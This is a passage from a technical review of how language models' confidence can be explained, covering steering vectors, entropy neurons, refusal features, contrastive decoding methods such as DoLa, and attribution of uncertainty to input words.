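Most steering results are averages, which can hide inputs on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B on 40 datasets covering personality traits, attitudes, truthfulness and other behaviours. In several datasets, steering had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs. Braun and colleagues found the same problem in about a third of all samples when they tested Llama 2 7B, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

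The effect of a small push on one input is $J(x)v$. Since $J$ depends on the input, the same vector can raise a logit gap in one context and lower it in another. Tan and colleagues traced some of the variation to the format of the options, though much of it remained unexplained. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though they had balanced the letters when making the vector.

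The activations used to make a vector can help predict whether steering will fail. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and backfired less often when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

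Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio is the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of the variances within each group over all dimensions. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 across models and datasets, and at 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

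They also created artificial activations with a known true direction. In this data, the ratio was closely related to how well the average difference recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This may explain why the ratio predicts success, and a high value could be some evidence that a vector is close to a real feature. But the artificial data was designed to have a single true direction, and it is unclear whether confidence has one.

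The study is correlational and uses only multiple-choice tests. Its ratio describes a whole dataset, so it can indicate that a vector will probably work on average, but not whether it will backfire on a single question, such as the one about Babbage. These studies also did not steer stated confidence, so they don't show how often confidence vectors move a score the wrong way.

### From a steering result to one score

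Suppose a researcher adds a vector at one layer of a model, and the model's confidence that Babbage was born in Cambridge falls from 80% to 40%. This shows that the score can respond to a change in that direction at that layer, in this model and with this prompt. It does not by itself explain why the score was 80% before the intervention.

In the two-number example, a typical answer has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so its gap is $G = 2a + b = 3$. The answer about Babbage has $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so its gap is 5. Steering along $a$ changes the gap by 2 per unit, twice as much as steering along $b$. But $a$ is the same in both answers, so the whole difference between their gaps comes from $b$.

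To explain this score, a researcher therefore needs to know the activation's actual value on this question as well as the effect of changing it. The researcher would replace only the part of the Babbage activation that lies along the vector with its value from a comparison run, such as one where the model rates its answer at 40%. If the score fell while the answer stayed the same, and swaps along random directions had no such effect, the researcher could say that the model was confident partly because its activation lay so far along that direction. Testing whether that position reflects fit, fame or a readiness to commit would still require cases in which the three vary separately.

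## Why the model produces one token rather than another

A model must produce an answer, such as "Cambridge", before anyone can judge how confident it was. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule, which is ordinary code outside the network, uses those probabilities to pick one. An explanation of the chosen token has to cover both steps, because different rules can pick different tokens from the same probabilities.

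Suppose token A has a probability of 0.40, token B has 0.30, and many other tokens share the rest. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it outputs A. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual alternatives, which adjust the distribution and then sample from it. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, so with *k* = 2 it outputs A 57% of the time and B 43%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, which at *p* = 0.6 is again A and B. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number before the softmax, which flattens the distribution if the number is above 1 and sharpens it if the number is below 1.

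If such a draw produces B, its probability explains why it could appear, but it appeared this time by chance. In the Babbage illustration, the model's internals can explain the probabilities of Cambridge and London, but only the random draws can explain why some runs gave one and some the other.

### Neurons that flatten the distribution

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies how a model controls the sharpness of its next-token distribution. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the widened vector inside an MLP block. When active, it adds a multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise some tokens' logits and lower others. A few, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons, have unusually large output vectors that barely change any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so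 these neurons probably do something useful.

Their effect runs through the final normalisation. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual vector by a measure of its overall size. Leaving out some constants,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U\, x}{\text{size}(x)}$$

where $x$ is the residual vector and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 numbers, the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. They make the vector larger without changing $W_U x$ much, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

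For example, suppose the vector has size 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of size 4 at right angles to it. The result has size 5, so all logits fall to three-fifths of their former value. If "Cambridge" had a logit of 5 and "London" had 4, they now have 3 and 2.4. The probability of "Cambridge" falls from 73% to 65%, but it is still ahead. Raising the temperature to 5/3 would have the same effect, but the network makes this adjustment itself and can vary it from token to token.

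To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held at its original value. This removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models, where these neurons must also work in another way.

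Splitting a logit into each component's direct contribution treats the normalisation as fixed, so it attributes to entropy neurons almost none of the change they cause.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. Stopping it from rising above its average made the model slightly better on tokens it had predicted correctly and much worse on some that it had confidently got wrong. When a passage of 100 tokens is repeated word for word, the model copies the earlier text with high confidence. Restraining the neuron during the repeat lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% in naturally occurring repetitions. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition made the neuron less active. Together, these results trace a causal path from the repeated text, through the head and the neuron, to the probabilities. This is an unusually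 complete explanation of confidence, but it covers a narrow situation in a small model.

### A pull towards common words

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. When a model can't predict the next token well from the context, it is sensible for its predictions to follow these frequencies. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the model's predictions tended to be closer to the frequencies when they were less certain.

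These neurons can change how the tokens rank. Suppose token A is a hundred times as common as token B, and a neuron adds 0.1 times each token's log frequency to its logit. A gains 0.46 relative to B, so it overtakes B if B was ahead by 0.3.

One neuron in Pythia lowered the model's confidence in an unexpected way, by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Pythia's predictions apparently favoured common tokens more than their true frequencies justify, so suppressing those tokens brought the predictions closer to the true frequencies.

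Both types of neuron affect confidence measured by token probability. An entropy neuron can lower the probability of "Cambridge" without making any other city a better candidate, so a drop in that probability need not reflect evidence for London. It is not known whether such neurons contribute to the large changes in token scores that Kim and Kang produced by varying the preceding text. Stolfo and colleagues tested models on ordinary text rather than questions and used entropy as a rough measure of confidence. They expect that other components also regulate confidence.

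### Answering or declining

The first token of a reply often determines whether the model answers. "Cambridge" begins an answer, while "I" may begin "I don't know". Entropy neurons hardly change the ranking of possible next tokens, so something else must usually determine which of the two the model produces.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activity down into features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others respond to names it can't. Strengthening the unknown-entity features made the chat model decline questions about familiar subjects. Strengthening the known-entity features made it invent facts about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no chat training,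 so chat training seems to have made refusal depend on recognition features that already existed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when it responds to a user. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress those features. The model therefore names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model made up a sport.

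The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

These interventions show that recognising a subject can cause a model to answer, but not that the model has checked the answer. Babbage's name should suppress the default whether the model then produces Cambridge or London, so the mechanism would explain why it answered but not why it chose the wrong city. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on a learned link with the subject are hard to distinguish from correct answers, as we would expect if recognising the subject is the main signal. The circuit in Claude also comes from a simplified replacement for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues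 report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Contrasting two layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is the best-known attempt to make answers more factual by changing the decoding rule. It uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get the distribution the model would produce if it stopped there.

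Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, perhaps because it is a plausible city name. The probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises in the later layers, so a rule that gives higher scores to tokens whose probability rises would favour it.

At each token, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the final distribution $q_N$ and discard every token whose probability is less than a tenth of the highest one.
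2. Use the logit lens to compute a distribution $q_j$ at each candidate layer. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one block of the network, such as the upper half, which the researchers choose using validation questions.
3. Select the layer $M$ whose distribution has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final one.
4. Score each remaining token by

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

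and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose layer $M$ gave the earlier tokens A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. The filter keeps tokens with a final probability of at least 0.04. The table adds two less likely tokens to show how the filter works.

| Token | Final layer | Earlier layer | Log ratio | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | Yes |
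| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 | Yes |
| C | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 5.70 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | Yes |

If only A and B pass the filter, B wins with a new probability of 82%. The filter is needed to exclude tokens like C, which has the highest log ratio even though its probability in the final layer is very low. But the filter can fail. The final layer gives D only 5%, yet if D passes the filter it beats both A and B, because candidates are scored by how much their probability grew, not by how high it is in the final layer.

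This arithmetic fully explains the choice between A and B once the two distributions are known. It also shows that A would have been chosen if B's earlier probability had been above 0.225. But it doesn't explain why the final layer gave B a probability of 0.30, or which heads and MLP blocks raised it from 0.05. It also doesn't show that B is true. B's probability may have risen because later layers retrieved a fact, detected that the sentence needed a place name, or copied a word from the prompt.

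### What DoLa improved

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA models from 2023. The table shows the results, in per cent, for open-ended answers to TruthfulQA.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
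| LLaMA 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa raised the combined score by 12 to 17 points, bringing it close to that of inference-time intervention. It needs no labelled answers and slowed generation by at most 8%. The 33-billion-parameter model became less truthful, though. Its combined score rose because it replied "I have no comment" to 8% of the questions instead of 38%, so for this model the method mainly changed whether it answered. On FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the true continuation of a passage, the gains were smaller, with accuracy rising by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

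A control in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation for the improvement. Chuang and colleagues contrasted the final layer with only the embedding layer, which comes before any attention and so contains nothing about the question except its most recent token. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B assigned 40.6% of its probability to true answers without DoLa, 61.7% with the embedding contrast and 63.8% with the full method. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from a contrast that can't have removed a half-formed answer, because the embedding layer doesn't contain one. The contrast may instead have penalised words that tend to follow the previous word whatever the question.

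Some of that gain also came from the scoring. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test because the results were better without it. The full method reached 63.8% without the softmax and 52.2% with it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) object that the raw scores aren't log-probabilities, so adding them up over an answer can favour or penalise it for its length. If every token scored 0.29, a ten-token answer would total 2.9 and a five-token answer 1.45.

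### Do facts arrive late?

DoLa is based on the claim that later layers add factual knowledge. Chuang and colleagues support this claim with an analysis of LLaMA 7B on about 3,250 news sentences, recording which layer's distribution differed most from the final one. It was the embedding layer 76% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 36% of the time for tokens in names, where it was a layer in the upper half of the network 59% of the time. The model's predictions evidently keep changing into the later layers when it produces a name.

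A late change in the model's prediction may not move it towards the truth. Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens on TruthfulQA to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then began to rise sharply at the same layer. If the probabilities of right and wrong answers rise together, favouring answers whose probability rises doesn't separate them.

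Other researchers' evidence for the idea has the same problem. In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked at Llama 2 7B just before it produced the name of Sun Yat-sen. The probability of "Sun" grew sharply in the higher layers, but so did those of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". They call all five factual tokens, though only "Sun" was right. The sharp growth seems to mark tokens that could be a name. If so, similar growth for places would not distinguish Cambridge from London.

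The logit lens also can only detect information that is already in the form the unembedding matrix reads. An answer might be present in the middle layers in another form and become visible later, when the model converts it into a prediction. A late rise in the answer's score under the lens therefore doesn't show that the model retrieved the fact late.

If the rationale held generally, DoLa should help most models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from seven families, trying several blocks of layers and filter thresholds for each. With DoLa, the original LLaMA 7B gave its highest score to the correct answer on 32% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 26%. Pythia 6.9B improved from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved on this measure, and Qwen2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, LLaMA 7B gained five points, and no other model gained more than one.

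### A nearly flat comparison

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a more basic problem in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On 1,000 trivia questions, the earlier distribution that DoLa selected was nearly uniform. Its average entropy, measured with natural logarithms, was 11.75, compared with 11.76 for a perfectly even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the 25 tokens with the highest logits in the early distribution was also in the final layer's top 25.

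If the earlier layer's distribution were perfectly flat, DoLa's contrast would divide every final probability by the same number. This would leave their order unchanged, so only the filter would have any effect. A nearly flat distribution can be worse, because meaningless differences can decide which token wins. If an early layer gave A a probability of 0.00001 and B half as much, B's log ratio would gain 0.69 relative to A's. That exceeds A's lead of 0.29 at the final layer, so B would win.

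*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter alone, without any contrast. In all three models tested, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the filter scored higher than DoLa on two sets of factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 50.0% right without the filter, 53.8% with it, and 53.1% or 53.2% with DoLa, depending on the block of layers. A filter that always keeps the most probable token can't change greedy decoding, so these gains presumably came from preventing random draws of unlikely tokens. DoLa beat the filter on open-ended TruthfulQA in most comparisons, although both methods did worse than ordinary decoding in Qwen and Mistral.

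The rule for selecting a layer is also less adaptive than its description suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that it consistently chose layer 16 when the allowed range was 16 to 31, and layer 0 when the range was 0 to 15. The distributions become steadily more like the final one at higher layers, so the largest divergence is usually at the lowest layer allowed. In their examples, this held even for the tokens of names such as Kilimanjaro.

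*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports a similar result for the original LLaMA 7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 in over 80% of cases on TruthfulQA. This is compatible with names behaving differently from other words in the news sentences, because most tokens in an answer aren't part of a name. But it means the researcher's choice of block often determines which layer DoLa uses.

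The choice of layer still matters. When Chuang and colleagues picked layers at random, LLaMA 13B's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages fell from 61.1% to 53.8%. But a single fixed layer, chosen with validation questions, usually did slightly better than the adaptive rule on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. The adaptive rule had the advantage on reasoning tasks, where the best fixed layer varied between samples of questions.

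### Choosing the layer by attention

To address these problems, Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's contrast but change how it selects the layer. They average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer to find how that layer distributes its attention over the preceding tokens. One version selects the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, and another selects the layer whose attention is most concentrated, as measured by entropy.

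In LLaMA 7B, the version based on differences in attention chose layer 16 as often as DoLa did, and its results were similar. The version based on concentrated attention spread its choices over layers 22 to 30. It put 62.8% of the probability on true answers, compared with DoLa's 56.5%, but ranked the best answer first slightly less often (33.4% against 34.6%). In Mistral 7B, the two selection rules produced almost identical scores, so a more varied choice of layer is not enough by itself to improve the results.

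These results also conflict with the earlier ones on whether DoLa works on Mistral 7B. Sakai and colleagues report that it raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first from 30.8% to 35.1%, while Da Silva and colleagues found no change from 32%. Scoring may explain the difference, since one group followed the original protocol and the other corrected it. Both groups used multiple-choice tests here, in which the model only ranks finished answers, so neither result shows which tokens it would have written.

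### Using the whole path through the layers

DoLa compares only two layers. He et al. fit a straight line to each token's logit over several upper layers and extend it to an imaginary layer beyond the last. Suppose A's logit is 5.0 at layers 30, 31 and 32, while B's is 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8. B's line reaches 5.4 at the imaginary layer 33, so B overtakes A.

The straight lines fit well near the top of the network, explaining about 90% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of that is automatic, because the fit uses fewer points as its starting layer moves up, and a line always fits two points perfectly. On the two sets of factual questions, the method did no better than the filter alone in any of the three models. It improved on the filter by 2.8 to 6.1 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The results therefore offer some evidence that extrapolation aids reasoning, but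 little that it uncovers facts.

Wu and colleagues argue that no single layer can be the right comparison for every token, because different tokens rise at different points. Their method treats each token separately. It divides the token's probability at each layer by the sum over the layers, takes the entropy $H(x)$ of the resulting shares, and multiplies the final probability by a factor that favours low entropy:

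$$\text{score}(x) = q_N(x)\, e^{-\lambda H(x)}$$

A token that rises suddenly has most of its total in the last few layers, so its entropy is low. If we use only the two layers from the earlier example for simplicity, A's entropy is 0.68 and B's is 0.41. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.202 and B scores 0.199, so A narrowly wins. With $\lambda = 2$, A scores 0.102 and B scores 0.132, so B wins, although the model is the same. Wu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ using validation questions, so an explanation of why B appeared would have to include the value of $\lambda$ as well as the path of B's probability.

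In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, this method raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 39.4% to 61.2%, compared with 49.0% for DoLa. Again, much of the change was in how often the model answered. Refusals fell from 20% to 6%. In Qwen2 7B, the share of truthful answers fell slightly while the share of informative ones rose. On trivia questions, where refusals get no credit, the Llama model's accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

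### Removing layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues replace the early distribution with one from a copy of the model that skips a few layers. This copy still runs the final stages that sharpen a prediction. The resulting distribution had an average entropy of 2.27, much closer to the full model's 1.37 than the early distribution's 11.75. On average, it also shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

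The method chooses which layers to skip by removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the model does on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. It considers only layers whose removal doesn't make the model's writing much less fluent. In the worked example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the selected layers were 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32. All are in the lower half, which is evidence against the view that facts enter mainly in the late layers. It doesn't refute that view, because removing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer.

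The method raised the model's combined score on open-ended TruthfulQA from 37% to 79%, compared with 53% for DoLa. The 79% overstates how well the method works, because the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a reason, and the automatic judges counted such replies as both truthful and informative. Accuracy on trivia questions rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%. The gain in mathematics was clearer, from 77.2% to 81.4%.

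The score in this method is $\log q_N(x) - \lambda \log q_P(x)$, where $q_P$ is the model's distribution with the layers removed. DoLa's rule corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, but Yu and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.3 for most question sets. If A and B had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 with the layers removed, B would overtake A only when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.16.

Those two numbers would now be easier to interpret than they are in DoLa. Removing the layers would have cut A's probability from 0.40 to 0.30 and B's from 0.30 to 0.05, so on this prompt the model depended on those layers far more for B than for A. This claim would be causal because it comes from an ablation. If A were "Cambridge" and B were "London", a researcher could then restore the layers one at a time to find out which of them supported London.

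## Attributing doubt to input words, reasoning steps and training examples

Ablating and restoring layers can show where in the network the support for an answer arose. Someone checking the answer may instead want to know which words in the prompt, steps in the reasoning or training examples made the model confident or unsure. Attribution methods try to answer this by dividing responsibility for the output among those words, steps or examples.

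### What the shares add up to

Most methods for attributing an output to input words explain a difference between two scores. If $f(x)$ is the score on the actual input and $f(x')$ is the score on a comparison input, called the reference or baseline, each word $i$ gets a share $\phi_i$, and in many methods

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, $f$ can be the logit of the label. There is no equally obvious choice of $f$ for confidence. Verbal confidence needs a number to represent it, such as the gap between the logits of high and low numbers, which Zhao and colleagues measured. Token-probability confidence is calculated for a whole sequence. A judgement about an answer depends on both the question and the answer, so the researcher has to hold the answer fixed while varying the question. If the answer changed too, the shares would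 mix doubt about Cambridge with doubt about London.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the whole response as the target. They score the prompt token at position $\mu$ by

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator is the average probability of the response over all the tokens that could have stood at that position, weighted by the model's probability for each token given the rest of the prompt. If "Cambridge" had a probability of 0.5 after the question about Babbage and 0.01 on average after the same question about other people, the name "Babbage" would score $\ln 50$, or 3.9. That score would mean the name made the response much more likely, but it wouldn't show whether the name made the response more likely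 to be true.

A single confidence score for a long answer has to cover several claims. "Charles Babbage was born in Cambridge in 1791 and designed the Analytical Engine" contains a wrong birthplace, a right year and a right invention. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) split the answers of five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, into single facts and measured confidence in each. Confidence often varied widely within one answer. Across answers, the whole-answer scores were distributed much like the scores of each answer's highest-scoring fact. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this fact dominates the whole-answer score and makes it overconfident.

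That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since two distributions near the top of a scale will look alike even if they are unrelated. Whole answers got higher stated confidence than their individual facts on both question sets (0.86 against 0.82 and 0.87 against 0.81, averaged over the models). But when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among samples, whole answers scored lower than their facts on one of the two sets. Still, attributing a single score for the Babbage sentence risks mixing doubt about the place with near-certainty about the machine.

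Attributions depend on the choice of reference as well as the choice of target. Suppose an uncertainty score equals $0.6ab$, where $a$ is 1 if the question contains an obscure name and $b$ is 1 if it contains an ambiguous verb. A question with both features scores 0.6. Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up the effects of small changes along a straight line from the reference to the input, gives each word 0.3 if the reference has neither feature. If the reference already has the obscure name, the method gives the verb all 0.6 and the name nothing. Both results are correct, because each explains how the question's score differs from the score of the reference used.

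Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the reference as one of five choices built into attribution methods and often left unstated. The others are what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and the quantity passed back through the network. They argue that no method is free of such assumptions, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The averaging that Shilpika and colleagues use in place of a fixed reference also involves a choice, because it relies on the model's own expectations about the missing token. Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attributions are not causal effects unless further assumptions hold about how the data arose.

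### Words that change an interval

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes uncertainty to the words of a question. The paper studies classifiers made by adding a new output layer to SmolLM3-3B and Llama 2 7B and training them on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. These classifiers choose an option and write no text, so the results don't directly cover the confidence a chat model states.

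An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the individual options. These classifiers can also give probability to a group of options without dividing it further. For a multiple-choice version of the Babbage question, such a classifier might give 0.1 to Cambridge alone, 0.1 to London alone and 0.8 to the pair. The lower probability of Cambridge is then 0.1, which is what belongs to Cambridge for certain, and its upper probability is 0.9, which includes everything that might belong to it. The gap between them, 0.8, is the credal width of Cambridge. If $m(S)$ is the probability given to a group $S$, the width of an answer $c$ is the total for all groups that contain $c$ and at least one other option:

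$$W_c = \sum_{S \ni c,\; |S|>1} m(S)$$

The width can distinguish cases with the same answer probabilities. Suppose one classifier assigns all its weight to the full group of four options, and another assigns 0.25 to each option alone. After an equal split, every option has a probability of 25% in both cases, but the width is 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. Researchers intend a large width to express a lack of knowledge rather than well-founded even odds, though Achara and colleagues say they have not independently validated that interpretation.

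To find which words affect the width, they use a method called Expected Gradients, with other MedQA questions as references. It blends the embeddings of a reference question and the real question in a random proportion and measures how sensitive the width is to each number in the blend. It then multiplies each sensitivity by the difference between the two questions and averages over many references and proportions:

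$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{B,\alpha}\left[(X_i - B_i)\,\frac{\partial W_c}{\partial Z_i}\right], \qquad Z = B + \alpha(X - B)$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings of the real question, $B$ holds those of the reference, and $\alpha$ is the proportion. The answer $c$ stays fixed, even if a change to the input would make the classifier prefer another option. The token ranking uses only the size of each contribution, so a highly ranked word may have widened or narrowed the interval.

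Achara and colleagues tested the method by setting the embedding of either the top-ranked token or a randomly chosen one to zero. Over 100 questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the width by 0.038 more than zeroing a random one in SmolLM3 and by 0.045 more in Llama, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. So the method finds tokens that the width is sensitive to. The advantage is modest, and since the random tokens could include words like "the", a method that simply ranked medical terms highest might pass the same test. An embedding of zeros is also unlike anything in ordinary text, so some of the change may be due to the unusual input.

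The width doesn't predict errors very well either. Its AUROC for separating wrong from right answers was 0.634 in SmolLM3 and 0.598 in Llama, compared with 0.680 and 0.671 for the probability of the chosen answer. So a reader of the highlighted words learns about the weaker of the two scores.

### How other answers get into a width

The classifier's raw output values rarely form valid probabilities. A correction step sets negative values to zero and, if the rest add up to more than 1, divides them by their total. With $u_c$ for the sum over groups that contain $c$ and other options, and $s$ for the total over all groups, the width becomes

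$$W_c = \frac{u_c}{s} \qquad \text{when } s > 1$$

Suppose the pair of Cambridge and London has a raw value of 0.6, and so does Bristol alone. The total is 1.2, so the width of Cambridge is 0.5. If a word in the question raises Bristol's value to 0.9, the total becomes 1.5 and the width of Cambridge falls to 0.4, although the classifier's raw values for Cambridge haven't changed. A word that ranks highly for the width of Cambridge may therefore have affected only Bristol's value. Totals above 1 are normal, occurring on at least 95.8% of test questions in all six versions of the classifiers that Achara and colleagues examined.

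Softmax probabilities work the same way, since raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Attributions of confidence measured by token probability therefore have the same ambiguity.

### Accurate shares of the wrong difference

Achara and colleagues also tested whether the attribution values were accurate, using another classifier and four invented medical cases. Each case had one version with a test result that distinguished between two diagnoses and one without it. With training questions as references, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of the tokens (the median correlation was 0.995). But the median gap between the sum of the contributions and the difference it should equal was 0.065, above the researchers' tolerance of 0.01. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the attribution values are accurate.

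Preparing the reference caused a less obvious error. To measure how much the test result matters, the researchers compared the case with the same case without it. The method compares texts position by position, and these two differed in length, so the researchers had to align them, which could mean repeating or dropping tokens and adding padding. In one case, the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when the classifier processed both versions normally, but raised it by 0.003 when compared against the aligned reference. The attribution accounted almost perfectly for the 0.003 rise but missed the 0.479 fall, which a doctor would want explained.

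In the same case, the test result received 2.07% of the total attribution when the references were training questions and 52.59% when the reference was the aligned version. It made up 8 of the 205 tokens, or about 4%, so its importance appears to depend on the choice of reference. Neither figure shows whether the classifier relied on it. The aligned reference automatically assigns zero attribution to any token that is the same in both versions, and an audit of the invented cases found that the order of the answers could reveal the solution. Measuring the width on the reference before and after preparing it is a simple precaution that requires no attribution.

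### Four kinds of doubt along a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and doubt that appears halfway through may not show in the final sentence. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to locate and name such doubt. (This Braun is not the author of the steering studies.) They tested three open-weight reasoning models: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral Small (24 billion).

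The analysis started from published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty. A separate language model sorted the words into four categories.

| Category | Some of its uncertainty words |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, confusing |
| Incompleteness | unknown, undetermined, unexplained |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconsistent, inconclusive |
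| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, unreliable |

The next step turns each word into a direction inside the model. In the last layer, each word $a$ already has one, its vector $w_a$ in the unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses the same vectors at earlier layers, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Braun and colleagues instead use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. It estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer $L$, averaged over many ordinary texts and over the current and later positions:

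$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad g_{\ell,a} = \bar J_\ell^{\top} w_a$$

($w_a$ includes the fixed rescaling before the unembedding.) In a residual stream of only two numbers, for example, the model might compute the score for the word "unclear" from the first number at the last layer, so $w = (1, 0)$. If a unit increase in the first number at layer 40 raises that score by 0.5 on average, and a unit increase in the second raises it by 2, then $g = (0.5, 2)$. At layer 40, the model's tendency to say "unclear" therefore depends mostly on the second number, which the logit lens would ignore.

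For each category, Braun and colleagues average the directions of the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words. They then adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles to one another, and measure how far the residual stream lies along each one at every token, two-thirds of the way up the network. This gives a map with one row per category and one column per token. When Qwen was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the map showed mostly incompleteness while the answer stated that Shakespeare never specified Hamlet's handedness. It shifted to conflicting evidence as the answer contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty.

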